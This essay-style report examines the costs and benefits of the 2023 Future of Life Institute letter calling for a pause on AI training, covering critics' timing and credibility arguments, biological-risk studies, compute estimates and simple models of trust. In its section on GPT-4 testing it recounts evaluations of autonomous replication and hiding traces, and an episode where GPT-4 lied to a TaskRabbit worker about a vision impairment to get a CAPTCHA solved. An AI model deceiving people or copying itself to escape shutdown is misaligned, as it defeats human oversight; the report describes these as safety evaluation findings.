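# The political and credibility costs of the 2023 call to pause AI

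## What did the 2023 letter ask for, and why did some worried experts object?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The institute and its co-signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no such pause followed. GPT-4, released about a week before the letter, was OpenAI's newest large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write, code and answer questions.

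People who fear advanced AI have disagreed about the letter. Some think the call for a pause came too early. They argue that it used up goodwill over models that could do little large-scale harm, gave opponents something to organise against, and left less support for restrictions later, when the world would need them. Others credit the letter with making AI risk a subject that governments could discuss.

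### What the pause covered

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for something narrower than its title suggests. The pause would apply only to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Training is the long and expensive computation in which a model acquires its abilities. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If the companies did not arrange one quickly, it said, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

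The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a few days after the letter, explained that AI research in general could continue, as could the use of products already on the market. The letter also urged developers to make existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. The FAQs suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by a threshold on the total computation in a training run, as a rough proxy for power, but gave no number. They said the call concerned only "a very small pool of actors".

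During the six months, laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research. The institute's staff admitted that this would take longer than half a year, but hoped a pause would "help channel the political will" for it. They cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for doing them safely. So by the institute's own account, much of the pause's value lay in what companies and governments would do afterwards, which is also where critics expected the damage.

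The letter is dated 22 March but reached the press on 29 March, when *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported the first count of names. The institute soon claimed signatures from more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The names that mattered more to researchers were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists in the field, whom the institute's staff had also consulted on the text. Some early signatures were false because the letter leaked onto social media before its planned release, and people added the names of others who had never signed until the institute tightened its checks. By 30 March, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) found plenty of hostile commentary and hardly any response from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google.

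The argument over timing goes back to one passage in the letter. OpenAI had written earlier that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they added computing power. The institute quoted this and replied, "We agree. That point is now." It argued that laboratories were racing one another, that their models were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", and that nobody could reliably understand or control them. The letter grouped together worries of very different severity, from propaganda and lost jobs to catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass death or of humanity losing control for good. It did not predict that the next model would cause a catastrophe, or set a date for one, though a hurried reader could easily have thought it did.

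### Objections from people who took the risk seriously

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was spending that year at OpenAI working on the foundations of AI safety, but stressed that he spoke only for himself. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), he called the idea of treating AI with extreme caution "far from absurd" and did not rule out that AI might one day need safeguards like those on nuclear weapons. But he asked the signatories four questions. Would their reasoning also have stopped the printing press or the Internet? Why should the pause last six months, rather than six weeks or six years? What would ever show that it was safe to resume? How could people who had ridiculed GPT as a parrot until the week before now call it an existential danger?

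Aaronson did not see a reason to act at that moment. He thought the story leading from a GPT-5 training run to everyone's death had too many gaps, and he wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to change his mind. His objection was about evidence, and he did not claim that asking for a pause early would make it harder to ask later.

In *Is it time for a pause?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2023) wanted AI development to slow down immediately. Ideally, she would have had it pause after GPT-4, since researchers now had models good enough to study. But she thought it was most important to pause later, when the next model "would be powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely", and she valued a halt in 2023 mainly as a step towards that. If the laboratories stopped for six months and then went straight back to work, she thought people might conclude that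 the exercise had been "performative or meaningless".

She would also have preferred that laboratories commit to outside audits of each new model for dangerous abilities. She noted that OpenAI might be the only company able to train anything beyond GPT-4 within six months, so the demand could look like an attempt by its rivals to catch up. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, was reportedly working on a competitor. She concluded that the letter "might help, or it might hurt".

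In the comments under Piper's post, a reader summarised a thread by the researcher Matthew Barnett, who had argued that "we have a limited budget of delays" and might do better to use it when seriously dangerous systems are closer. This is the idea of political capital, the limited stock of trust, attention and favours that a group can use to get policy adopted. If the stock is fixed, whatever a group uses to pause models of roughly GPT-4's ability won't be available when a more dangerous model arrives. Barnett's point depends on the stock being fixed, but campaigns sometimes build support as they go. Piper raised this question when she wondered whether a small first step would make larger ones easier or confuse the issue.

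The letter also put credibility at risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who later joined OpenAI, worried that calling for a pause in 2023 was crying wolf and would interfere with future alarms. When a warned-of harm does not appear, listeners trust the warner less and discount the next warning. A group can use up political capital by asking for a lot, even when its warning is right, but it loses trust in this way only if people think the warning has failed.

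The kind of reaction Aschenbrenner feared had already appeared that June. A writer in the libertarian magazine Reason (2023) listed old predictions that had not come true, including a forecast that 75 percent of animal species would be extinct before 2000, and concluded that readers should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt". The writer used the pause letter as the example of such fears, and so held other people's false alarms, about wildlife and oil, against its signatories. The worry about timing was that people would later cite the letter itself as a false alarm.

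This report takes Aschenbrenner's objection from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who collected reactions to the letter as they came in. Mowshowitz's own position has become slightly puzzling. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he answered an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had partly blamed overheated warnings for the organised backlash against AI safety. Mowshowitz blamed business interests far more, but he conceded that his own side had made some errors. The pause letter, he wrote, "was a mistake and I said so at the time".

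But in his post from the time, *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), Zvi wrote, "My overall take is that I am positive about the letter," and he repeated in the conclusion that he was happy it had come out. He objected that the letter mixed up job losses with human extinction, and that it would let developers build powerful systems only once everyone was confident of good effects, a standard he thought close to a disguised ban. He disagreed with Aschenbrenner about timing, however. He doubted that a GPT-5 would threaten humanity and expected the pause itself to change little, but he valued it as practice for later coordination. He endorsed the physicist Jess Riedel's argument that people who want coordination later should begin now, even if now is in some sense too early, and added that by the time it is no longer too early, it is already too late.

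Zvi may have changed his mind later in 2023, since he ended the post by saying he was still thinking everything through. By July 2026, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, he distinguished preparing for a slowdown from slowing down, which he had thought premature until shortly before. But the 2026 remark is poor evidence that he, or sympathetic observers like him, saw the letter as a mistake when it appeared.

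His 2023 defence also has a weak spot. He told critics that the pause was "not a political proposal", because it needed only the agreement of the companies, four at most, that could train beyond GPT-4 in the next six months. The letter, however, called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act. A private request to four companies uses little political capital, but the institute made it in the same paragraph as a public demand on governments, which uses more.

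### Other arguments against a pause

Much of the opposition to the letter had nothing to do with its date. Three arguments in particular turn up again and again beside the timing objection:

- Chips keep improving during a halt, so when it ends developers could train much larger models at once, and a sudden jump is harder to handle than steady progress.
- The developers who obey a pause are likely to be the more careful ones, so it lets less careful companies, or China, catch up.
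- A temporary ban may never lift, as happened with moratoria on some other technologies.

Someone who holds any of these objections could oppose a pause in any year. The timing objection comes from people who expect to want a halt eventually but think 2023 was the wrong moment to ask for it. In practice the arguments overlapped, and Barnett, for example, made all of them.

That autumn Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity whose community includes many people worried about AI, hosted a written debate on pausing. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) that many of the debaters had signed the letter, yet the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause. He called the letter a "watered-down compromise" and thought people had signed it to show support for one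 or another of the stronger positions it stood between. Most of them expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case the pause would have stopped nothing.

This was a small group of committed writers, so their silence does not show what the 30,000 signatories wanted. It does suggest that some prominent signatories supported the letter's general aim but cared little about the specific policy it proposed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about AI, also thought the letter was a step in the right direction, but he declined to sign because he considered six months far from enough.

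Several debaters objected to the timing and preferred what Alexander called a surgical pause. They argued that if the world gets only one six-month pause, it should come right before someone builds dangerous AI, because safety researchers learn more from more advanced models. (A related proposal, the conditional pause, would start only when tests show a specified dangerous ability without adequate safeguards.) Alexander noted that nobody may know when dangerous AI is about to be built. The handful of safety researchers he had asked also told him that they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. If that was typical, waiting for better models to study was a weak reason to delay a pause in 2023, though the worry about using up political capital would remain.

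### The case for having spoken early

Supporters of the letter tended to judge it by its effect on public debate. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, also commenting under Piper's post, wrote that it was putting AI safety "inside the Overton window", the range of policies that politicians can support without serious harm to themselves. Respectable people could now raise the subject without being laughed at, and Miller thought this was probably worth far more than the pause could ever be. Piper, hearing from people in Silicon Valley and Washington, found that slowing AI down had become a much more mainstream view than it had been six months earlier. That period began well before the letter, so some of the shift must have had other causes, most likely ChatGPT and GPT-4.

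The institute's staff claimed political results within days. In the FAQ they noted that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on AI ethics. But they called a halt by the companies their "central hope", and it is hard to tell how much they counted on getting one. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. Disappointment may have affected his memory, but a comment from the time also describes an aim that the letter could achieve even if every laboratory ignored it. Under the copy of Zvi's post *On the FLI open letter* on the forum LessWrong, someone who had seen the "kitchen side" of the effort wrote that one hope had been to create common knowledge, so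 that the many people who were afraid of whatever came after GPT-4 would find out how many others were afraid too.

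## How dangerous were the models the pause would have stopped?

Critics of the letter's timing assumed that the models a pause would have stopped in 2023 could do little catastrophic harm. The pause covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, most of which did not exist yet, so people who argued about the danger that March were reasoning from GPT-4 and guessing how much more capable the next models would be.

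### What testers found in GPT-4

OpenAI published some evidence about GPT-4's risks when it released the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a system card, which is a developer's account of a model's risks and what it has done about them. Before the release, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to test whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, which means obtaining money and servers, copying itself onto the servers and running without human help. People might not be able to switch off a model that can do this.

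ARC's researchers put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. They tested whether the program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. They also tested it on smaller tasks, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding its traces. They found GPT-4 "ineffective" at the full task.

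The testers had given GPT-4 a good deal of help. In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), an interview about her team's work at ARC, Beth Barnes explained that they had no good way to connect the model to the internet, so a person acted as its browser and clicked where it directed. Sometimes a person chose the most promising of several outputs, or corrected an invented fact, to see whether the model would succeed with that fault fixed. It still got stuck; in a phishing campaign, for instance, it could identify the steps but sent the email before building the website that the email linked to.

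But ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the tasks it was failing. The team also did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test that version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the risk reliably. Barnes did not sound especially reassured either when she said in June 2023, "Models today can in fact do a bunch of the basic components."

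In one episode from these tests that became famous, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The Future of Life Institute cited this in its FAQs as a sign of what malicious people could do with such systems. The episode shows that GPT-4 could deceive someone to finish a task, but this was a single step in a much longer job that GPT-4 could not do.

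OpenAI had also hired red teamers, experts who act as attackers, to ask GPT-4 about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They finished their research faster with the model than with search engines, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy. It could identify mutations that change how a pathogen causes disease, and readily re-engineered some harmful compounds that were already described online. The red teamers could not get it to design new ones, and its longer answers were often vague or wrong. OpenAI concluded that nobody could make such a weapon with GPT-4 alone, although it might make the information easier to get. In hacking, the model could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them.

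### Two experiments on biological attacks

A model that saves someone a few hours of reading is much less dangerous than one that enables an attack. In January 2024, ten months after the letter, two groups published studies that tried to measure how much a language model adds to what people can already find online.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three play malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, planning an attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security then scored the feasibility of the twelve plans from 1 to 9.

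Plans made with a language model averaged 3.30, and plans made without one averaged 3.52. Chance could easily produce a gap that small (p = 0.64). The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models were not capable enough to help plan such an attack.

Twelve plans is a small sample, though, and the people on a team seem to have mattered more than the software. RAND added three teams to one scenario. Two had operational experience but little background in biology or language models, and their plans scored lowest and third lowest of all fifteen. The third was skilled at bypassing models' safeguards and produced the best plan, but its members got the biology mostly from reading academic papers carefully. (Fewer experts graded that plan, and they skipped a round of discussion that had lowered the other scores.) One of the two models refused so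 many questions that its users went back to searching the web. The experiment therefore partly measured how well the safeguards worked, and a model without them might have helped more.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared people who used the internet alone with people who also used GPT-4. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, and randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 got a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone, in sessions of up to five hours, on five tasks that covered the steps from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. The graders did not know who had used the model.

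Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Answers also became somewhat more complete, but people did not work faster. OpenAI called the effect "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

OpenAI had tested many outcomes at once, and some tests would come out positive by luck, so it required stronger evidence for each. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had looked only at total accuracy. OpenAI also acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects, and that missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm. For anyone worried about catastrophic risk, the gain of 0.88 points matters more than its lack of statistical significance.

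In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) argued that both groups may have overstated their conclusions, RAND because it had examined only the ability to write a plan. Neither group had anyone do laboratory work. They could therefore have missed some danger if models turned out to be good at helping with that work, but the need for it is also a reason to think that better information would not help most attackers much. Mouton and colleagues noted that only 36 of the 209,706 attacks in a database of terrorism over fifty years involved a biological weapon, about 0.017 percent (the report misprints it as 0.0001), and that the median number of deaths was zero.

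### What was in training that summer

None of this involved a model that the letter would have stopped, but at least one such model was under way. At Google's developer conference in May, seven weeks after the letter, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company's next model, Gemini, was "still in training" (Google, 2023). Epoch AI dates the largest version, Gemini Ultra, to 6 December 2023.

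Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Google used about 5.0 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train Gemini Ultra, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. By this measure, which the Future of Life Institute had suggested, Gemini Ultra was roughly 2.4 times as large as GPT-4, while GPT-4 was nearly 70 times as large as GPT-3. Epoch's figures are rough, and the true ratio between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 could be close to one or well above 2.4, but the increase was almost certainly much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

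Gemini Ultra is also the only model released within a year of GPT-4 that Epoch puts clearly above it in training compute. Epoch's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus are 2.2 and 1.6 × 10^25, so a pause defined by computing power might have missed both. The list may be incomplete, since OpenAI disclosed very little even about how it trained GPT-4, and companies rarely announce failed training runs. Developers can also build more capable models with the same computing power by improving their methods.

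GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the first successor to GPT-4 with a published replication test comparable to ARC's. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI had it attempt tasks such as loading an open-source language model onto a rented cloud account and writing software to support a fraud. GPT-4o completed some of the steps, but in 100 trials it never finished a task. Epoch estimates that training it took nearly twice as much computing power as training GPT-4. GPT-4o belonged to the class of models that the letter wanted to halt, and it was trained later and with more resources than most of those in progress in mid-2023, but it was still far from being able to survive on its own.

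In March 2023 nobody could be sure how dangerous these models would be. OpenAI had accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would guess the next word of a text, using test runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and it could also predict performance on many programming problems. But it warned that some abilities "remain hard to predict", and none of the forecasts in its report concerned dangerous ones. Barnes thought evaluators should start to check closely once a model was significantly more capable than GPT-4. She also wanted developers to scale up in fairly small steps, with a check at each, "not 100xing training compute in one go". Gemini Ultra was a modest step by that standard, which is a better reason to think the risk was low than GPT-4's failures in the tests. But this reason relies partly on hindsight, because Pichai had not disclosed how big Gemini was.

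### When developers began to report danger

Anthropic issued its first major warning about one of its own models in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against theft and against misuse for weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it did not say it had found this ability. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution against biological misuse with ChatGPT agent.

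Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". RAND published their paper less than two years after it published the report by Mouton's team, which had found that models gave no measurable help. The two are hard to compare, because Brent and McKelvey argued from examples of what models would explain, while Mouton's team compared people who had a model with people who did not. Improvements in the models probably explain some of the difference in findings, but the change of method may explain part of it.

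On hacking, a developer went from being unable to rule out a danger to saying it had found one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had anything similar. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an outside review by Epoch AI that June, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, though it was less clear how much better the model was at finding them. Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in 2023 and 2024 it had been unclear what form the risks would take, but that "now the risks are clearly here". He expected that biological risks might soon follow, and perhaps serious risks from autonomous AI not long after. Amodei had a reason to place the turning point late, because he was partly defending Anthropic's earlier decision not to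 ask for stricter laws, but the company's actions fit his account.

Evidence on autonomous replication has come more slowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a measurement of GPT-5 by METR, the group that grew out of Barnes's team. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person roughly two and a quarter hours, whereas researchers had estimated that replication would require tasks lasting weeks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies from 2025. One had models attempt a few combined scenarios and found weak signs that they could replicate. The other tested many separate skills and found that the models fell short. The review rates the evidence overall as "speculative". Both studies are over a year behind the best models of late 2026, so they are more useful for judging what the 2023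 models could do than what today's can.

If laboratories had obeyed the letter at once, the six-month pause would have ended in September 2023. Anthropic's precaution over Opus 4 came 20 months after that date, and the restricted release of Mythos came 31 months after it. These dates depend partly on when companies began to look for dangerous abilities. Developers did not publish thresholds for them until late 2023, and before then a company could have crossed one without having to say so. Even so, the length of the gap and the tests on GPT-4 and GPT-4o support the critics' premise about the models of 2023 fairly well.

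### Why the lack of a catastrophe proves little

The absence of a catastrophe since the letter is weaker evidence of low risk than the test results, though people often cite the two together. A 1 percent risk produces no harm 99 times out of 100, so an observer can hardly tell it from no risk after a single quiet period.

Suppose someone in March 2023 thought the next models were equally likely to carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe or no chance at all. After those models were released without harm, that person should lower the probability of the more dangerous view from 50 percent to about 49.7 percent. Seeing more models released without harm adds less evidence of safety than one might expect. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. If each had carried a separate 1 percent chance of catastrophe, which would be a reckless level of risk, the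 world would still have had a 72 percent chance of getting through all of them unharmed.

The tests are better evidence because they bear on how a catastrophe would happen. A model that cannot set up a copy of itself with a credit card and a cloud account will not escape that way, however many times people run it. But testers can rule out only the dangers they think to test for.

### A sum for two periods

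It is possible to put the argument about timing into a short sum. Let p1 be the chance of catastrophe from the models that a pause would stop, and q the chance that developers heed the call. Let p2 be the chance of a later catastrophe if nobody restricts AI by then. The call may also change the chance that governments or companies adopt restrictions in that later period. It raises this chance by g, for instance by making the subject respectable, and lowers it by d, through lost trust or stronger opposition. If a pause removes the whole of the early risk and later restrictions remove the whole of the later risk, the call does more good than harm when

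p1 × q + p2 × (g − d) > 0

If p1 is 1 percent, q is 5 percent and p2 is 20 percent, the direct benefit is 1 percent of 5 percent, or a 0.05 percentage point reduction in the chance of catastrophe. These numbers are only illustrative, but a low q seems fair because Max Tegmark later said he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. Dividing the benefit by p2 gives 0.25 percentage points, the net loss of later support that would cancel it out. With these numbers, the call was a mistake if it cut the chance of later restrictions from 40 percent to 39.7 percent.

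| Early risk (p1) | Chance the call is heeded (q) | Later risk (p2) | Net loss in the chance of later restrictions that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 0.25 points |
| 0.1% | 5% | 20% | 0.025 points |
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 1.25 points |
| 1% | 50% | 20% | 2.5 points |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 1 point |

Counting all of Gemini Ultra's risk as removed favours the letter, because a six-month halt would mostly have postponed the model, but assuming that later restrictions would work perfectly favours the critics. If those restrictions only halved the later risk, the call could lose twice as much support, or half a percentage point in the first row, before it did more harm than good.

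The sum also leaves out a pause's possible effects on the technology itself. Extra time for safety research would lower p2, but a sudden jump in model size when the pause ended would raise it. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to consider a similar delay, and they predicted that holding the model back for another six months would ease the race between developers. If they were right, a harmless model can still add to the danger by making harmful ones arrive sooner, and p1 doesn't capture that.

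Most rows of the table give a figure of about a quarter of a percentage point or not much more, and nobody can measure so small a change in the chance that governments will act. People who accept that the models of 2023 carried little risk therefore have to estimate g and d, because arguing about those models cannot settle the matter. This applies to the letter's defenders as much as its critics, since with the first row's numbers a net gain of one percentage point in later support would be worth four times the call's expected direct benefit.

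## How could an early call for a pause cost credibility later?

No AI catastrophe has followed the warnings of 2023. For Aschenbrenner's worry about crying wolf to come true, listeners would also have to distrust the people who warned them because of this, and then do less about a real danger than they would have done if the first warning had never come.

### A scenario for 2028

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, worried in mid-2023 that that spring's warnings about AI, including the pause letter, "may have been too successful too soon". He thought AI capable of causing human extinction was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30. But prominent scientists and company heads had already publicly warned of the risk, and politicians had begun to stake their reputations on it.

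In his scenario it is 2028 and no such AI has arrived. People have had several years of useful products, along with the kinds of harm AI ethics researchers had always stressed, perhaps somewhat worse than expected but far from catastrophic. The "2023 furore is starting to look a bit silly", and people compare it to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of population and resources that critics treat as a failed prophecy. But the world is just entering the most dangerous period, and its leaders are harder to convince because they remember how foolish the last alarm made people look.

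Ó hÉigeartaigh still thought that such broad concern might turn out to be necessary, even if dangerous AI was decades away. He wanted advocates to say clearly that nobody knew when it would arrive, to plan for the embarrassment of politicians who had spoken up, and to stop assuming that everyone now agreed with them.

Readers who replied to Ó hÉigeartaigh's post disagreed about how the public would later judge the early warnings. One expected AI to be so impressive by 2033 that few people would accuse anyone of having cried wolf in 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted this as a strong counter-argument. But another reader thought that people who benefit from impressive systems, and see no large-scale harm, would become less willing to admit that there is a risk. Someone else pointed out that campaigners against nuclear war and climate change had held public attention for decades although their worst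 fears had not come true.

His date is still more than a year away, but AI has moved faster than he thought most likely. Developers began to report serious dangers from their own models in 2025 and 2026, which left less time for the warnings of 2023 to look silly. Even so, the reaction he feared came early. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Sacks, an investor advising the White House on AI, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Around the same time, Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI (AI with the general abilities of a human) had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

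To rebut particular predictions, Sacks noted that five American companies were competing closely, so no single model had pulled ahead and taken all the power. He added that models still needed people to give them context and check their output. The pause letter had not forecast a single winner, but Sacks blamed "Doomers" in general for the failed forecast, so people who had never made it could lose credibility too.

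However, this isn't good evidence that the letter made Sacks trust its signatories less, because he had never trusted them. He also hedged more than his opening line suggests, and said that the situation could change.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, warns in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* of a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". He signed the pause letter himself, but he blames people who say that AGI is close, and argues that their melodrama draws attention away from cybercrime and misinformation.

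By the end of 2025, people who had warned about AI felt that policymakers no longer heeded them. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, most of whom remained as committed as before. Interviews with the people who gave the warnings can't establish why officials seemed to have stopped listening, though. Lost trust is one possible reason, and organised opposition is another.

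### If companies had obeyed

The loss of credibility Ó hÉigeartaigh describes could happen even if everyone ignored the call for a pause. If companies did pause, the end of the pause could damage credibility in another way.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, addressed this problem later in 2023. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him alone. But he was much less sure about campaigning for a pause, because he thought it might lead to only a partial one.

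Governments might, for example, ban large training runs for a while but let companies keep improving their methods, refining finished models and stockpiling chips. Karnofsky thought that if such a ban ended because of "a sense that the pause advocates had 'cried wolf'", progress might become extraordinarily fast, much faster than if nobody had paused, with a fiercer international race. Lost trust would end the ban too soon, when companies had saved-up improvements ready to use. No such ban took effect, so events since 2023 haven't tested this part of the argument.

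Karnofsky still thought a ban in American law would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without controls on chips. He expected more agreement on responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to testing for dangerous abilities and to stopping if its safeguards fall behind. People who consider the risk remote can support such a policy because they don't expect the tests to find anything. A halt under the policy should also be harder to dismiss as a false alarm, since it would begin only after the tests had found a dangerous ability.

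An obeyed pause might also have made the next one easier. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, mentioned both possibilities in a comment. A pause could be the practice for later that Zvi had hoped for, on the principle that "policy wins beget policy wins", or it could teach people to associate the words "AI pause" with an "overreaction to a big nothing". Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had a particular reason to worry about the second outcome, because he expected truly dangerous AI to come from something other than large language models. If he is right, a pause on language models would look needless even in the long run, and the same people would have to ask for another when the dangerous kind appeared.

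A reader told Byrnes that people could describe an uneventful pause in two ways. They could say that the safety crowd had been terrified of chatbots, forced everyone to stop and found nothing scary, or that researchers had needed time to catch up and had used it. The reader thought advocates could encourage the second account by announcing beforehand what the pause was for and what would count as success. Byrnes agreed that it was stupid to blame people for sensible preparation against something that turned out to be minor, but he thought advocates had to take such blame into account because politicians would.

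A correct warning can also damage credibility if people heed it. The disaster doesn't happen, and the less informed may conclude that the warning was false, as a reader of the essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* observed. For example, programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug in software that stored dates with two-digit years. Very little broke on 1 January 2000, and many people now remember it as a panic.

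### How far should trust fall?

It is possible to work out how much trust a careful listener should withdraw after a harmless warning. Suppose the listener gives even odds that a warner is reliable or an alarmist. A reliable warner speaks up when the risk of disaster is 5 percent, and an alarmist when it is only 0.1 percent. Then no disaster happens. That outcome had a 95 percent chance if the warner was reliable and a 99.9 percent chance if the warner was an alarmist. Bayes' rule weighs each explanation by how strongly it predicted what happened, so the chance that the warner is reliable becomes

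(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 48.7 percent

The listener has learned almost nothing. Even after five such warnings, all harmless, trust should still be about 44 percent.

If the listener instead believes that a reliable warner speaks only when disaster is at least 90 percent likely, the 0.95 in the formula becomes 0.10, and one warning with no disaster after it cuts trust from 50 percent to 9.1 percent. If the listener correctly understood each warning to mean a 5 percent chance of disaster, it would take about 46 warnings without a disaster to reduce trust that much.

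The table also shows how much danger the listener expects the next time the same person raises the alarm. This is the average of the risk when a reliable warner raises the alarm and the risk when an alarmist does, weighted by the listener's trust in the person.

| Harmless warnings so far | Trust, if heard as 5% | Danger expected next time | Trust, if heard as 90% | Danger expected next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
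| 0 | 50% | 2.6% | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 48.7% | 2.5% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 47.5% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 43.7% | 2.2% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

So in this example, nearly all the lost trust comes from the gap between the risk the warner meant and the risk the listener heard. In the second row, the listener who misheard the first warning has lost most of their trust, yet still takes the next warning more seriously than the listener who understood the first. The exaggeration backfires only after a second quiet outcome. A group might therefore gain by sounding certain if it expects to warn people just twice, but if it sounds certain about every new generation of models, people will soon stop listening.

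The Future of Life Institute attached no probability to its warning, so readers had to infer one from the size of its demand. Someone who wants governments to halt an industry's most advanced work sounds very sure of disaster. That inference is a bad one when the possible harm is huge, because even a small risk can then justify a warning. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* points out that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, a shepherd should accept up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack, and so should shout even when the risk is 2 percent.

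Listeners can also apply a correct figure to the wrong event. One safety advocate put the chance of doom at about 90 percent if someone builds AI far more capable than people. A listener who applies that figure to each new chatbot will think the advocate has been wrong many times.

Weak responses to a warning don't always come from lost trust either. A reader replying to the wolf essay noted that answering the call is a burden on the neighbours. A wasted trip up the hill might be a tenth as bad for them as the loss of someone else's sheep, so they should come only if the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, the shepherd is right to call, but the neighbours are right to stay in bed even if they believe him. Companies would have borne most of the cost of a pause, and most signatories very little of it. Companies or governments that ignore a later warning may be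 making the same calculation as the neighbours.

The listener in the example learns only from whether disasters happen, but real listeners can also read test results and ask a warner to explain. The example also treats each warning as a separate claim, which doesn't suit a danger that grows. Scott Alexander has compared AI to an experimental drug. A doctor tells a patient that 100 milligrams may be unsafe, then says the same of 250 and 500, and each time the patient is fine. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander argues that a warning that "this will happen eventually, and it might be now" is not proved wrong each time the disaster doesn't happen.

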